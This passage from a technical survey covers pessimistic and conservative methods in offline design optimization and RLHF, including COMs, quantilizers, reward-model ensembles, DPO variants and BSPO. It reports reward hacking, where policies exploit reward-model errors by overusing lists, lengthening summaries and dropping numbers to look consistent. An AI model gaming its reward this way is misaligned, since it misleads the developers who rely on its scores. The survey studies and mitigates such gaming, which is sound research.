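The earlier design example, with its useful parameter renamed w, shows how this can work. The true objective is f = w − 10v², every recorded design has v = 0, and the surrogate is f̂ = aw + cv. Ordinary regression gives a = 1 and may leave c at 0.5. Suppose the recorded values of w have a variance of 1, α = 1, and the 50 step sizes add up to 1. Ascent from a recorded design then adds a to w and c to v. Training lowers the score at that end point, which pushes both a and c toward zero. Fitting the data pulls a back toward 1, so it settles at 0.5, but c goes to 0 because the data don't constrain it when every recorded v is 0.

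| Surrogate | End of the search from w = v = 0 | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, a = 1 and c = 0.5 | w = 1, v = 0.5 | 1.25 | −1.5 |
| Conservative, a = 0.5 and c = 0 | w = 0.5, v = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The conservative surrogate underestimates the quality of its own design and moves w only half as far, but the design is still better than the starting point. COMs would also remove c if v improved designs instead of ruining them, because the data contain no information about the effect of v.

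A very small α leaves the surrogate almost unprotected, while a very large one stops the search from leaving the data at all. The right value also depends on the scale of the objective. Trabucco and colleagues therefore set a limit τ on the difference that α multiplies:

minimize ½ · E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²], subject to: E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)] ≤ τ

During training, the algorithm raises α when the difference exceeds τ and lowers it when the difference is smaller. Because the measured values are first rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, setting τ = 0.5 means that 50 steps of ascent may raise the predicted value by half a standard deviation on average. The researchers used τ = 0.5 for all continuous tasks and τ = 2 for sequences of letters.

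Their main theoretical result is that, for a large enough α,

E[f̂(x_T)] ≤ E[f(x_T)]

where x_T is the end point of ascent from a recorded design and the average runs over starting designs. The proof assumes that the true objective changes no faster than some fixed rate and that the surrogate can change considerably faster. It also smooths the data with random noise, assumes that every design has some chance of being an end point, and treats the network as so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its parameters during training.

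The bound covers the average of the end points, so the surrogate can still overrate individual designs, including the one an engineer would build. The final search also starts from the best recorded design instead of a typical one, which adds an error term that grows with the distance between the end points reached from the two. The algorithm chooses α to satisfy τ, which doesn't ensure α is as large as the proof requires.

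### How COMs compared with ensembles

Trabucco and colleagues tested COMs on seven tasks from *Design-Bench*. They compared COMs with plain gradient ascent, which makes good designs worse on some of these tasks, and with two versions of gradient ascent on an ensemble of networks. One version maximizes the mean of the networks' predictions, and the other maximizes the minimum, which is a simple form of pessimism because a design scores highly only if every network predicts a high score.

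The first results column gives the published average score for the best of 128 proposals, on the benchmark's normalized scale. The next column removes the task of designing a controller for a hopping robot from this average, using the published statement that COMs scored about 1.3 times as high as the best earlier method on that task. The last column gives the published average for the median proposal on all seven tasks.

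| Method | Best of 128, seven tasks | Best of 128, without the hopping robot | Median proposal, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.750 | 0.70 | 0.464 |
| Ensemble minimum | 0.829 | 0.74 | 0.529 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.852 | 0.73 | 0.528 |
| CbAS | 0.699 | 0.79 | 0.444 |
| Inversion network | 0.745 | 0.80 | 0.574 |
| COMs | 0.985 | 0.81 | 0.590 |

COMs had the highest average score, but its large lead depends on the hopping robot task, where scores can go far above 1 and so count for more in a plain average. On the other six tasks, COMs was only slightly ahead of the two methods that use generative models. It was still clearly better than plain gradient ascent, and it used one network design for every task.

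The ensemble minimum scored lower than the ensemble mean over seven tasks, but this is weak evidence that this form of pessimism hurts. The difference comes entirely from the hopping robot, where the minimum scored 1.391 and the mean 1.586, with standard deviations of about 0.5 between runs. On the other tasks the two were nearly equal. On Ant, both ensembles improved on a single network, but their best scores, 0.479 and 0.445, were below the best recorded design's score of 0.565.

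An ensemble protects only where its members disagree. In the example with w and v, taking the minimum of several surrogates stops the search from moving v if some have a positive c and others a negative one. If the signs of c are independent across five networks, all five agree one time in 16. With 50 parameters like v, the search will on average find about three on which the whole ensemble is wrong in the same direction. Real networks with the same architecture and data probably agree more often. COMs needs only one network because it searches for the surrogate's overestimates directly.

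Median scores suggest that much of COMs' benefit comes from not damaging good designs. The median COMs proposal scored 0.519 on Ant and 0.885 on D'Kitty, compared with 0.134 and 0.509 for plain gradient ascent. But the best recorded designs already scored 0.565 on Ant and 0.884 on D'Kitty, so the typical COMs proposal did not really improve on them.

COMs was also less sensitive than plain gradient ascent to the length of the search. Plain gradient ascent could do well if stopped at the right step, but its designs soon got worse after that. On the two tasks where Trabucco and colleagues varied τ, larger values made the search more stable. This is puzzling because larger values allow a weaker penalty, which should make the search less stable if the penalty were the only source of stability.

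Later methods have outperformed COMs on at least some tasks. On TF Bind 8, for example, the ranking method RaM scored 0.981, compared with 0.945 for COMs, though the figures come from separate papers.

### What the data have to cover

The three-option guarantee extends to decisions in sequence. Jin and colleagues' algorithm works backward from the last of H steps. For each state and action, it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts an uncertainty Γ, and limits the result to the range of possible returns. The policy takes the action with the highest result. If every estimate is within Γ of the truth, the policy π̂ satisfies

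f(π*) − f(π̂) ≤ 2 · E[Γ₁(s₁, a₁) + … + Γ_H(s_H, a_H)]

where π* is the best policy and the average runs over the states and actions that π* would encounter. Uncertainty about anything π* never does drops out, so the data need not cover every possible action. Earlier theories usually required coverage of that kind, which real datasets rarely provide.

When rewards and dynamics are linear in known features, and the data cover the best policy's path well enough, the gap in expected reward between the learned policy and the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√K for K recorded episodes, so four times the data halves it. Jin and colleagues also prove that no offline algorithm can remove the remaining uncertainty about the best policy's path, and that their algorithm is nearly optimal in this setting.

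Many papers summarize coverage with one number. Let C be the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits a pair to how often the data contain it. If a pair makes up 10 percent of the best policy's visits and 1 percent of the data, C is at least 10. If the best policy visits a pair that the data never contain, C is infinite, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. A single ratio leaves out how difficult it is to learn what is needed. The more detailed bound in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) combines coverage with how much the outcome varies for each state and action.

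Kidambi and colleagues show that missing coverage harms every offline method, whether or not it is cautious. For any small share of time that the best policy spends outside the data, they construct a task on which every offline algorithm falls short of that policy by an amount that grows with the share. MOReL's worst-case loss is larger by only a logarithmic factor. Data quality also mattered in their experiments. MOReL scored 6,028 on Half Cheetah and 3,663 on Ant with a million steps from a partly trained policy, but only 2,698 and 1,001 with the same number of steps from a random one.

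Good coverage isn't always enough, however. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study data in which each recorded episode has one overall score and no rewards for individual steps. Their pessimistic algorithm fits a reward for each step to these totals and comes within ε of the best policy after a number of episodes proportional to

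H⁴ · C/ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the length of the episodes thus requires 16 times as many of them. They prove that the dependence on H and ε is unavoidable, and obtain a similar result when the data are comparisons between episodes. But if an episode counts as a success only when every step succeeds, any offline method may need on the order of 2ᴴ episodes, even when C is small and the dynamics are deterministic. One overall failure doesn't show which of the H steps went wrong.

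These theorems also assume that the learner can represent the relevant value functions, which Steier says is rarely possible to check in practice.

### The costs of caution

Pessimism rules out real improvements along with false ones. On TF Bind 8, where plain gradient ascent already works well, COMs reduced the best score from 0.977 to 0.945 and the median from 0.609 to 0.497. This is consistent with the theory, which only limits how far the result can fall short of options the data support.

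A conservative method can also do worse than much simpler ones on good data. MOPO was tested on a hopping-robot dataset that mixed expert runs with weaker ones. It scored 23.7, while MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 56.0 and a policy trained to imitate the data scored 111.9. MOReL, which is also pessimistic, scored 108.7 on the same dataset, so MOPO's low score may be due to how it estimates uncertainty or how strong its penalty is, rather than to pessimism itself.

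Choosing that strength is difficult without new measurements. In the three-option example, subtracting less than 0.6 standard errors selects C, the worthless option with the lucky measurement. Subtracting between 0.7 and 2.9 selects B, the best option, and subtracting more than 3 selects A. The averages alone don't show which setting is right. Yu and colleagues advise a larger λ if u underestimates the model's error and a smaller λ if u overestimates it, but an offline user has no direct way to tell which is the case in unfamiliar states. MOReL's threshold is hard to choose for the same reason. Trabucco and colleagues' fixed values of τ worked across their tasks. Researchers with a benchmark can confirm such a choice against true scores, but an engineer with a single dataset and a new problem can't.

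The guarantees also depend on knowing how wrong an estimate might be, which is hardest far from the data. Kim and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates from neural networks, including ensembles, can be less reliable in practice than those from Gaussian processes. Where there is no data, a network's uncertainty estimate depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

The lower bound f̂(x) − u(x) is itself a learned objective, so an optimizer can exploit it wherever f̂ is too high and u is too small. Suppose one option in 1,000 is badly overrated, and the uncertainty estimate catches 99 percent of these. One option in 100,000 still has a falsely high lower bound. Better uncertainty estimates allow a longer search before the optimizer finds such an option, but an unlimited search will still find any that remain.

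Steier recommends estimating coverage before using an offline policy. If coverage is poor, Steier advises reporting a range for the policy's value and waiting for more data before deploying it.

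## Conservative methods in RLHF

RLHF had its own conservative method, the KL penalty, before researchers applied pessimism to it. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting point π₀, whether or not the reward model's scores for the answers are uncertain. A pessimistic method instead subtracts more from a score where the learned objective is less certain, as MOPO does for unfamiliar states.

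### The KL penalty as a safeguard

Suppose π₀ produces answers A and B equally often and the reward model gives them the same score, but labelers have judged thousands of answers like A and none like B. Training with a KL penalty raises the probability of both by the same factor, whereas training on a lower bound of the reward would favor A. The KL penalty also discourages answers that are rare under π₀, even if labelers have judged many of them.

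The penalty is a reasonable substitute for a measure of uncertainty when π₀ wrote the answers that labelers compared, but often it did not. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used a public dataset of conversations with answers written by a 52-billion-parameter model, but trained a different model as the policy, so staying close to the policy's starting point did not guarantee staying close to the data. They add that a developer wants the policy to move away from π₀ wherever the improvement is certain.

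*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the strength of the KL penalty is hard to choose, because a strong penalty keeps the policy from good answers that the reward model can judge reliably, while a weak one lets it reach answers that the reward model cannot judge. Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acted like early stopping fits this criticism.

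### Quantilizers

Alignment researchers also proposed a way to limit optimization without estimating uncertainty. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, described this method, called quantilizers, in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings and may cause a market crash if its objective contains nothing about crashes.

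A q-quantilizer ranks the possible outputs of a base policy π₀ by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. To approximate one with q = 0.01, a developer can draw 1,000 answers from π₀, score them, and return one of the ten best at random. With q = 1, the quantilizer is the same as π₀. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer over everything π₀ can produce.

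Answers in the top share become 1/q times as probable as before, and the rest become impossible. No answer's probability therefore rises by more than a factor of 1/q. Let c(x) be any cost that the score leaves out, with c(x) never negative. Then

E[c(x)] under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · E[c(x)] under π₀

If one in a million of π₀'s answers causes a serious accident, at most one in 10,000 answers from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does. This bound holds even if the developer does not know what the accidents are or how they relate to the score. Among all policies that satisfy the bound for every possible cost, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score.

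Capping every probability ratio is stricter than limiting KL divergence. In the earlier example, where one output in 1,000 is flawed but scores very highly, a quantilizer with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats has q = 1/365 and returns a flawed output 37 percent of the time. At the same divergence, best-of-n returns one 63 percent of the time, and the best policy under a KL penalty returns one 89 percent of the time.

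The protection depends entirely on the base policy. With q = 0.001 in the same example, the top share consists of the flawed outputs, so the quantilizer returns only those. The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains why the base policy may be safe enough when it imitates a human teacher. Teachers may forget to include some failures in a reward function, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves, so the forgotten failures should be rare in their own behavior.

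Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It raises no answer's probability by more than a factor of n, so its expected cost is at most n times that of π₀. Neither method can distinguish an answer the reward model scores reliably from one it overrates.

### Ensembles of reward models

Ensembles provide an estimate of where the reward model is unreliable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons and combined their scores f̂₁ to f̂₅ in three ways:

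- mean: (1/5) · Σᵢ f̂ᵢ(q, x)
- worst case: the lowest of the five scores
- uncertainty-weighted: the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores

A large enough error in one model can still raise the mean, so the mean is not pessimistic. The table shows how each rule scores an answer that one model overrates and a slightly better answer on which all five models agree.

| Rule | Scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 | Score 1.5 from all five |
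|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1.5 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

An optimizer that uses the mean chooses the overrated answer, and the other two rules prevent this. The worst-case rule has no setting to tune, but the right weight λ on the variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the mean by ten and the variance by a hundred, so λ must be a tenth as large to keep the same balance.

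The experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design with open models. The gold reward model, trained on human preferences, had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and most of the proxy reward models had 44 million. The five proxies in each ensemble differed only in the random starting weights of their output layer and the order of their training data. Because human labelers often disagree, Coste and colleagues also repeated the experiment after reversing 25 percent of the gold model's labels.

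The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization, with or without label noise. Taking the ensemble's mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Without label noise, all three rules ended with gold scores up to about 30 percent higher than the average for single reward models. With noise, the scores were up to about 75 percent higher. These figures compare scores at the end of optimization. Where the gold score under a single reward model had already peaked and fallen, a developer able to stop at the peak would have gained less from an ensemble.

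Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of strength 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 0.2, and the final gold score was much lower. Ensembles also helped with more data and with larger reward models, including ones almost as large as the policy.

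### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion using comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues.

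The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 candidate answers, they ranked different answers first more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased this disagreement because it moved the policy toward answers that scored well under the particular reward model in use.

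Combining scores also requires a common zero, because each reward model's zero is arbitrary and shifting it can change which score in an ensemble is lowest. Suppose one model scores answers A and B at 0 and 1, and another scores them at 11 and 10. The worst-case rule picks B. If the second model's scores were all 20 points lower, the rule would pick A, even though each model would still rank the two answers in the same order. Eisenstein and colleagues removed this ambiguity by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

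Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked best. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n selection with the largest reward models beat the initial policy 85.3 percent of the time with a single model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90 percent with an ensemble from five runs. Pessimistic rules for combining the models' scores usually did no better than the mean. Under reinforcement learning, a larger reward model used as the judge still detected overoptimization with many of the single-run ensembles, but with ensembles from several runs it did so only for the smallest reward models. A separate language model that had not seen the preference data detected more overoptimization, which suggests that the larger reward model shared some of the ensembles' errors.

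The ensembles from several pretraining runs also failed to prevent some exploits. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly 50 percent of the assistant's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

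A simple calculation shows the limit of averaging. Suppose each reward model's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The average of k models has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance from 1 to 0.6, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5. If all the models overrate lists by the same amount, every combination rule rewards lists.

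The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, and an ensemble can expose random mistakes relatively easily because its members fit them differently. Human comparisons also contain systematic biases, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, which every member can learn and exaggerate. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence, which gave the optimizer more opportunity to find shared errors.

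### Uncertainty from a single reward model

An ensemble of five reward models scores every answer five times and usually keeps all five models in memory. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several versions that need fewer computing resources. Reward models can share most of their network and have separate output layers, or share the network and add small trainable modules called LoRA adapters, which one comparison found more effective against reward hacking. Developers can also average the parameters of several reward models into one. This reduces the computation needed for scoring, but the averaged model gives no measure of disagreement.

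Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from one reward model. Its last layer turns an answer into a list of numbers e, called an embedding, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The uncertainty of an answer is

u = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where M is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of eeᵀ over the answers in the preference data, and b sets the overall scale. Suppose embeddings have two components, λ = 1, and the data contain 99 answers with embedding (1, 0). M then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so another answer with embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of b/10. An answer with embedding (0, 1), unlike anything in the data, has an uncertainty of b.

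Their method, AdvPO, finds the output weights, among those consistent with the data, that give the whole policy the lowest average reward, rather than subtracting u from each answer's score. Suppose a policy produces answers with embeddings e and −e equally often. Subtracting each answer's uncertainty u from its score lowers the policy's average reward by u. But any change to the weights that lowers one score raises the other by the same amount, so the average is certain even though the individual scores are not. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalties on individual answers, and report better policies in human-assisted evaluations on dialogue and summarization.

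The estimate assumes that the embedding contains the information needed to judge an answer. If the reward model represents a correct proof and a subtly wrong one almost identically, both will count as equally familiar. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly object that methods of this kind account for the limited number of comparisons but not for what pretraining failed to teach the model.

### Why the best fit to the comparisons can fail

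Pessimism can help even when the reward model has the right form. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The standard reward model is the one that makes the observed comparisons most likely. They construct a problem with four possible answers in which a policy that maximizes this reward model falls short of the best answer by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the data contain. A pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

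A smaller example shows how more data can fail to help. Answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Labelers compare A with B many times but compare B with C only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C wins that comparison 27 percent of the time. If C wins, the best-fitting reward model gives it the highest score allowed, because no other comparison includes C. A policy that then chooses C instead of A loses 2 points of true reward, so the average loss is about 0.54 no matter how often labelers compare A with B.

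Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic version considers every set of reward weights close enough to the best fit and judges a policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it:

lower bound for π = the minimum, over plausible weights θ, of E[θ · (φ(q, x) − v)]

Here φ(q, x) lists the features of an answer x drawn from π, and v lists the features of a reference answer. Subtracting v matters because comparisons give information only about differences between rewards. Without it, uncertainty about the overall level of the rewards could make even a well-understood answer look risky. In the example, one comparison leaves a wide range of plausible rewards for C, so the lower bound on C's reward is low and the policy chooses A.

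As in offline reinforcement learning, the guarantee only requires the data to cover the answers the best policy would give. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor in their setting. They acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. As practical approximations, they suggest conservative Q-learning or a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and they say their analysis provides a theoretical reason for such penalties.

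### An imitation term for direct preference optimization

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, turned a similar kind of pessimism into a small change to DPO, the method that trains a policy directly on comparisons. Their starting point is a contest between the policy π and a reward model g:

maximize over π the minimum over g of: η · (E_π[g] − E_base[g] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)) + L(g)

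L(g) is the usual loss on the comparisons, so g has to fit the data reasonably well. Among the reward models that do, g is the one that makes the policy look worst compared with a baseline policy. η sets the degree of pessimism. A policy can do well only if it beats the baseline under all the reward models that fit the data well.

Under certain conditions, choosing g first and π second gives the same solution. Substituting the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then removes the reward model, as in DPO. What remains is

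DPO loss − ηβ · E_base[log π(x | q)]

The added term is the supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains the policy to imitate the baseline's answers. The developer can use the preferred answers in the dataset as the baseline.

Imitation helps because comparisons leave much of a DPO policy undetermined. In the earlier example with three answers, the DPO loss is the same whether the policy gives the two compared answers 50 percent each or gives them 1 percent each and the unseen third 98 percent. With the preferred answers as the baseline, the imitation term, which is the average of −log π over those answers, is 0.69 for the first policy and 4.61 for the second, so it favors the answers that people have seen.

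DPO already contains a KL penalty, but Liu and colleagues point out that its strength β only changes the size of the policy update from each comparison, whereas the imitation term also changes the update's direction. They added the imitation term to the training of two chat models with about 7 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO substantially reduced the probability of the preferred answers during training, and the imitation term made that decline smaller. The models trained with it also scored higher on standard chatbot benchmarks than those trained with ordinary DPO.

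*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) extends this objective in two ways. During policy optimization, it subtracts ω times an answer's length from its reward to counter the bias toward long answers, one of the errors that whole ensembles share. It also gives each comparison an adjustable error term, penalized by λ per unit, to limit the influence of wrong labels. With λ = 0.5, a label that strongly contradicts the reward model affects the scores no more than a label on two answers with equal scores. The length penalty works only because researchers already knew about the length bias, and it gives no protection against exploits that nobody has noticed.

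### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that these objectives are not pessimistic enough. It proves that DPO with an imitation term can lose its theoretical guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Language models don't satisfy this condition in practice. The result does not contradict the improvements that Liu and colleagues measured.

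Their broader argument is that KL divergence understates how little the data show about rare answers. They measure coverage with the average probability ratio under the new policy:

C = E_π[π(x | q) / π₀(x | q)]

Suppose a policy always gives an answer that has a probability of 1 percent under π₀. Then C is 100 and the KL divergence is 4.6 nats. If the answer's probability is instead one in a million, C is a million and the KL divergence is 13.8 nats. The divergence only triples, although labelers would need 10,000 times as many samples from π₀ to see the second answer as often as the first.

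A short calculation connects C to the reward model's errors. The average error under the new policy equals the average under π₀ of the error multiplied by π/π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|E_π[f̂ − f]| ≤ √(C · E_π₀[(f̂ − f)²])

If the average squared error on π₀'s answers is 0.01 and C is 100, the reward model can overestimate the policy's value by at most one point. The theorem on catastrophic Goodhart shows that limiting the KL divergence gives no such guarantee.

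Chi-squared divergence, defined as ½(C − 1), penalizes C directly. Under this penalty with strength β, the best policy has

π(x | q) / π₀(x | q) = max(0, (f̂(q, x) − c)/β)

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. With β = 0.1, a lead of two points adds 20 to the ratio π/π₀, whereas under a KL penalty it multiplies the ratio by about 485 million.

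Huang and colleagues combine both divergences in χPO, which changes one line of DPO. With ρ = π(x | q)/π₀(x | q), the implicit reward changes from β · log ρ to β · (ρ + log ρ). Making an answer 1,000 times as probable as it is under π₀ therefore requires the implicit reward to rise by about 1,006β in χPO, compared with 6.9β in DPO. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to match any given policy depends on that policy's C, whereas methods without pessimism generally need data that cover every policy they might choose. Huang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization occurs partly because existing algorithms use the data poorly, and not only because the data lack information.

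However, the guarantee is weak for policies far from π₀. C is at least e raised to the KL divergence, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. At 10 nats C is at least 22,000, and at 50 nats it is at least 5 × 10²¹. Coste and colleagues plotted reinforcement learning runs out to 150 nats. No dataset could cover such policies by this measure, which treats every distinct text as a separate item. Coverage can be much easier to achieve when it is measured by the features of answers, as in Zhu and colleagues' theorem, but this requires knowing which features matter.

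### Restricting the policy to supported answers

Dai and colleagues' method, BSPO, tries to keep the policy inside the region where the reward model has data, without penalizing distance within that region. They train one network with two outputs. One output is the reward, and the other predicts the next token in the reward model's training data. Write b(a | s) for the predicted probability of token a after text s. A token is supported if b(a | s) is above zero. During reinforcement learning, the value of each token is

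Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)] if b(a | s) > 0, and the lowest possible value otherwise

The usual formula still applies to supported tokens, so their values are unchanged under a policy that uses only those tokens. Dai and colleagues prove that, in theory, this procedure steadily improves the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. They contrast it with ensembles and uncertainty penalties, which can lower the scores of familiar answers as well as unfamiliar ones.

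Dai and colleagues tested whether support indicates reliability by pairing each answer produced during RLHF with one from the initial policy. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9 percent of pairs when the new answer contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1 percent when it contained an unsupported one. Unsupported answers became more common as training continued, so the difference may partly reflect how far the policy had been optimized against the proxy. They report that BSPO prevented overoptimization better than the methods they compared it with.

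Support is hard to define for text. A neural network normally gives every token some probability, so a developer has to choose how small a probability counts as zero. Longer answers are more likely to contain an unsupported token. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of being unsupported, an answer of 500 tokens has a 39 percent chance of containing at least one. The reward model can also overrate an answer whose tokens are all supported. Lists made up 8 percent of the preferred answers in Eisenstein and colleagues' data, so a rule that excludes only unsupported tokens would probably not have stopped the policy from overusing lists.

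### Using both kinds of caution

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, argue that a penalty for distance and a penalty for uncertainty do different jobs. Their method, BRAID, is for designing DNA, RNA and images, but it has the same structure as RLHF. It begins with a generative model p₀ trained on a large collection of valid designs, and fine-tunes that model to score well on a reward model f̂ fitted to a smaller set of measured designs. The target distribution is

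p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · e^((f̂(x) − u(x))/α)

where u(x) is an upper limit on the reward model's error and α sets the strength of the KL penalty. One way to obtain f̂ − u is to train several reward models on resampled data and use the lowest score, much like the worst-case rule for ensembles.

A KL penalty cannot replace u, because a design can be valid and still unlike any that researchers have measured. An uncertainty penalty cannot replace the KL penalty either, because it does not use what the generative model has learned about validity. The error bound in BRAID's theory also applies only to valid designs, so u may be far too small for an invalid one.

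Suppose α = 0.5 and p₀ gives 98 percent of its probability to ordinary designs, for which the reward model's score f̂ and the uncertainty estimate u are both 0. Designs A and B each have a probability of 1 percent under p₀, and both have f̂ = 2. Design A is good and resembles many measured designs, with u = 0.5. Nothing like design B has been measured, so its u is 4. Design C is invalid and has a probability of one in a billion, but its f̂ is 4 and its u is wrongly estimated at 0.5.

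| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL only | 26% | 26% | Almost 0 |
| Uncertainty only | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Both | 17% | 0.02% | Almost 0 |

With only the KL penalty, the optimizer produces the unmeasured design as often as the good one, and with only the uncertainty penalty, it always produces the invalid design. With both, it produces mostly ordinary designs and a useful share of A. A weaker KL penalty would raise that share, but if α were small enough, the optimizer would produce mostly C again.

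Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning results are consistent with this argument, since a pessimistic ensemble and a KL penalty worked better together than either did alone. If each method addresses a different part of the problem, that would also explain why a small KL penalty was enough alongside the ensemble, which accounted for much of the reward model's uncertainty.

### Can offline caution make later exploitation worse?

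Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more cautious initial training led to more exploitation when training continued. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, where a larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀. They then trained each version further by reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems, with the average score of three small reward models as the reward. The true objective was the share of correct answers. Their measure of damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

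This is weak evidence. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The gap is the predicted reward minus the accuracy, after each is divided by its starting value. It was mostly negative, whereas exploitation would make it positive. The measure of damage counts only the moments when the gap was positive. In the least conservative run, the gap fell to about −3 million, probably because a starting value was close to zero.

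The proposed explanation is also doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a large β reduces the variety of the policy's answers, which leaves less room for real improvement. But the three policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of that variety, at 0.81 to 0.82. Sahoo and colleagues also state that entropy falls as β rises, but their own proof shows the opposite. The later training used a stronger penalty when β was larger, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of offline caution. Sahoo and colleagues call for tests with more values of β, other models and other tasks. Those tests would also need to keep the later penalty fixed and report accuracy without dividing it by a starting value.

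## How far these are the same problem

The strict version of the claim is that RLHF with a fixed reward model is offline MBO in which the design is a text and the surrogate is a reward model. Kim and colleagues conclude from the resemblance that developers could train language models with the conservative methods of offline design, because reward models are uncertain and open to exploitation. Liu and colleagues trace overoptimization to distribution shift and uncertain rewards, the same causes that design researchers give for bad designs. The strict claim holds for a reward model's errors in predicting its raters, as long as the reward model stays frozen. It does not cover the raters' own errors, or a policy that can influence its training data.

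### RLHF in the notation of offline design

An offline design problem asks for an x with a high f(x). Uehara and colleagues write it as a search for a probability distribution p over designs:

maximize over p: E[f(x)], for x drawn from p

The problem is unchanged, because the best p puts all its probability on the best design. RLHF adds a prompt q:

maximize over π: J(π) = E[f(q, x)], for prompts q and answers x drawn from π(x | q)

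Liu and colleagues and *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (2024) both treat RLHF as a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which the learner sees a context, takes one action and receives one reward. The context is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. Individual tokens do not need to be treated as separate actions, because the dynamics of text generation are known and the reward model scores only the finished answer.

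| Offline design | RLHF with a fixed reward model |
|---|---|
| Design x | Answer x to a prompt q |
| Measured value y of one design | Label for which of two answers won |
| Surrogate f̂(x) | Reward model f̂(q, x) |
| Search for a high f̂(x) | Training for a high average f̂(q, x) |
| True value f(x̂) | Average true value J(π) |

With a single prompt, the two problems differ only in that RLHF's data are comparisons, a minor difference since some design researchers also train surrogates to rank. With many prompts, RLHF is a large family of design problems that share one surrogate and one policy. This adds a source of error, because the policy's prompts may be distributed differently from those in the comparisons, as Liu and colleagues allow. A reward model fitted mostly to answers about cooking may score answers about tax law inaccurately, even if the policy hasn't changed.

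The guarantee for pessimism also applies here. If no score is wrong by more than u(q, x), the answer with the highest lower bound is worse than any other answer x by at most 2u(q, x).

### Raters who are systematically wrong

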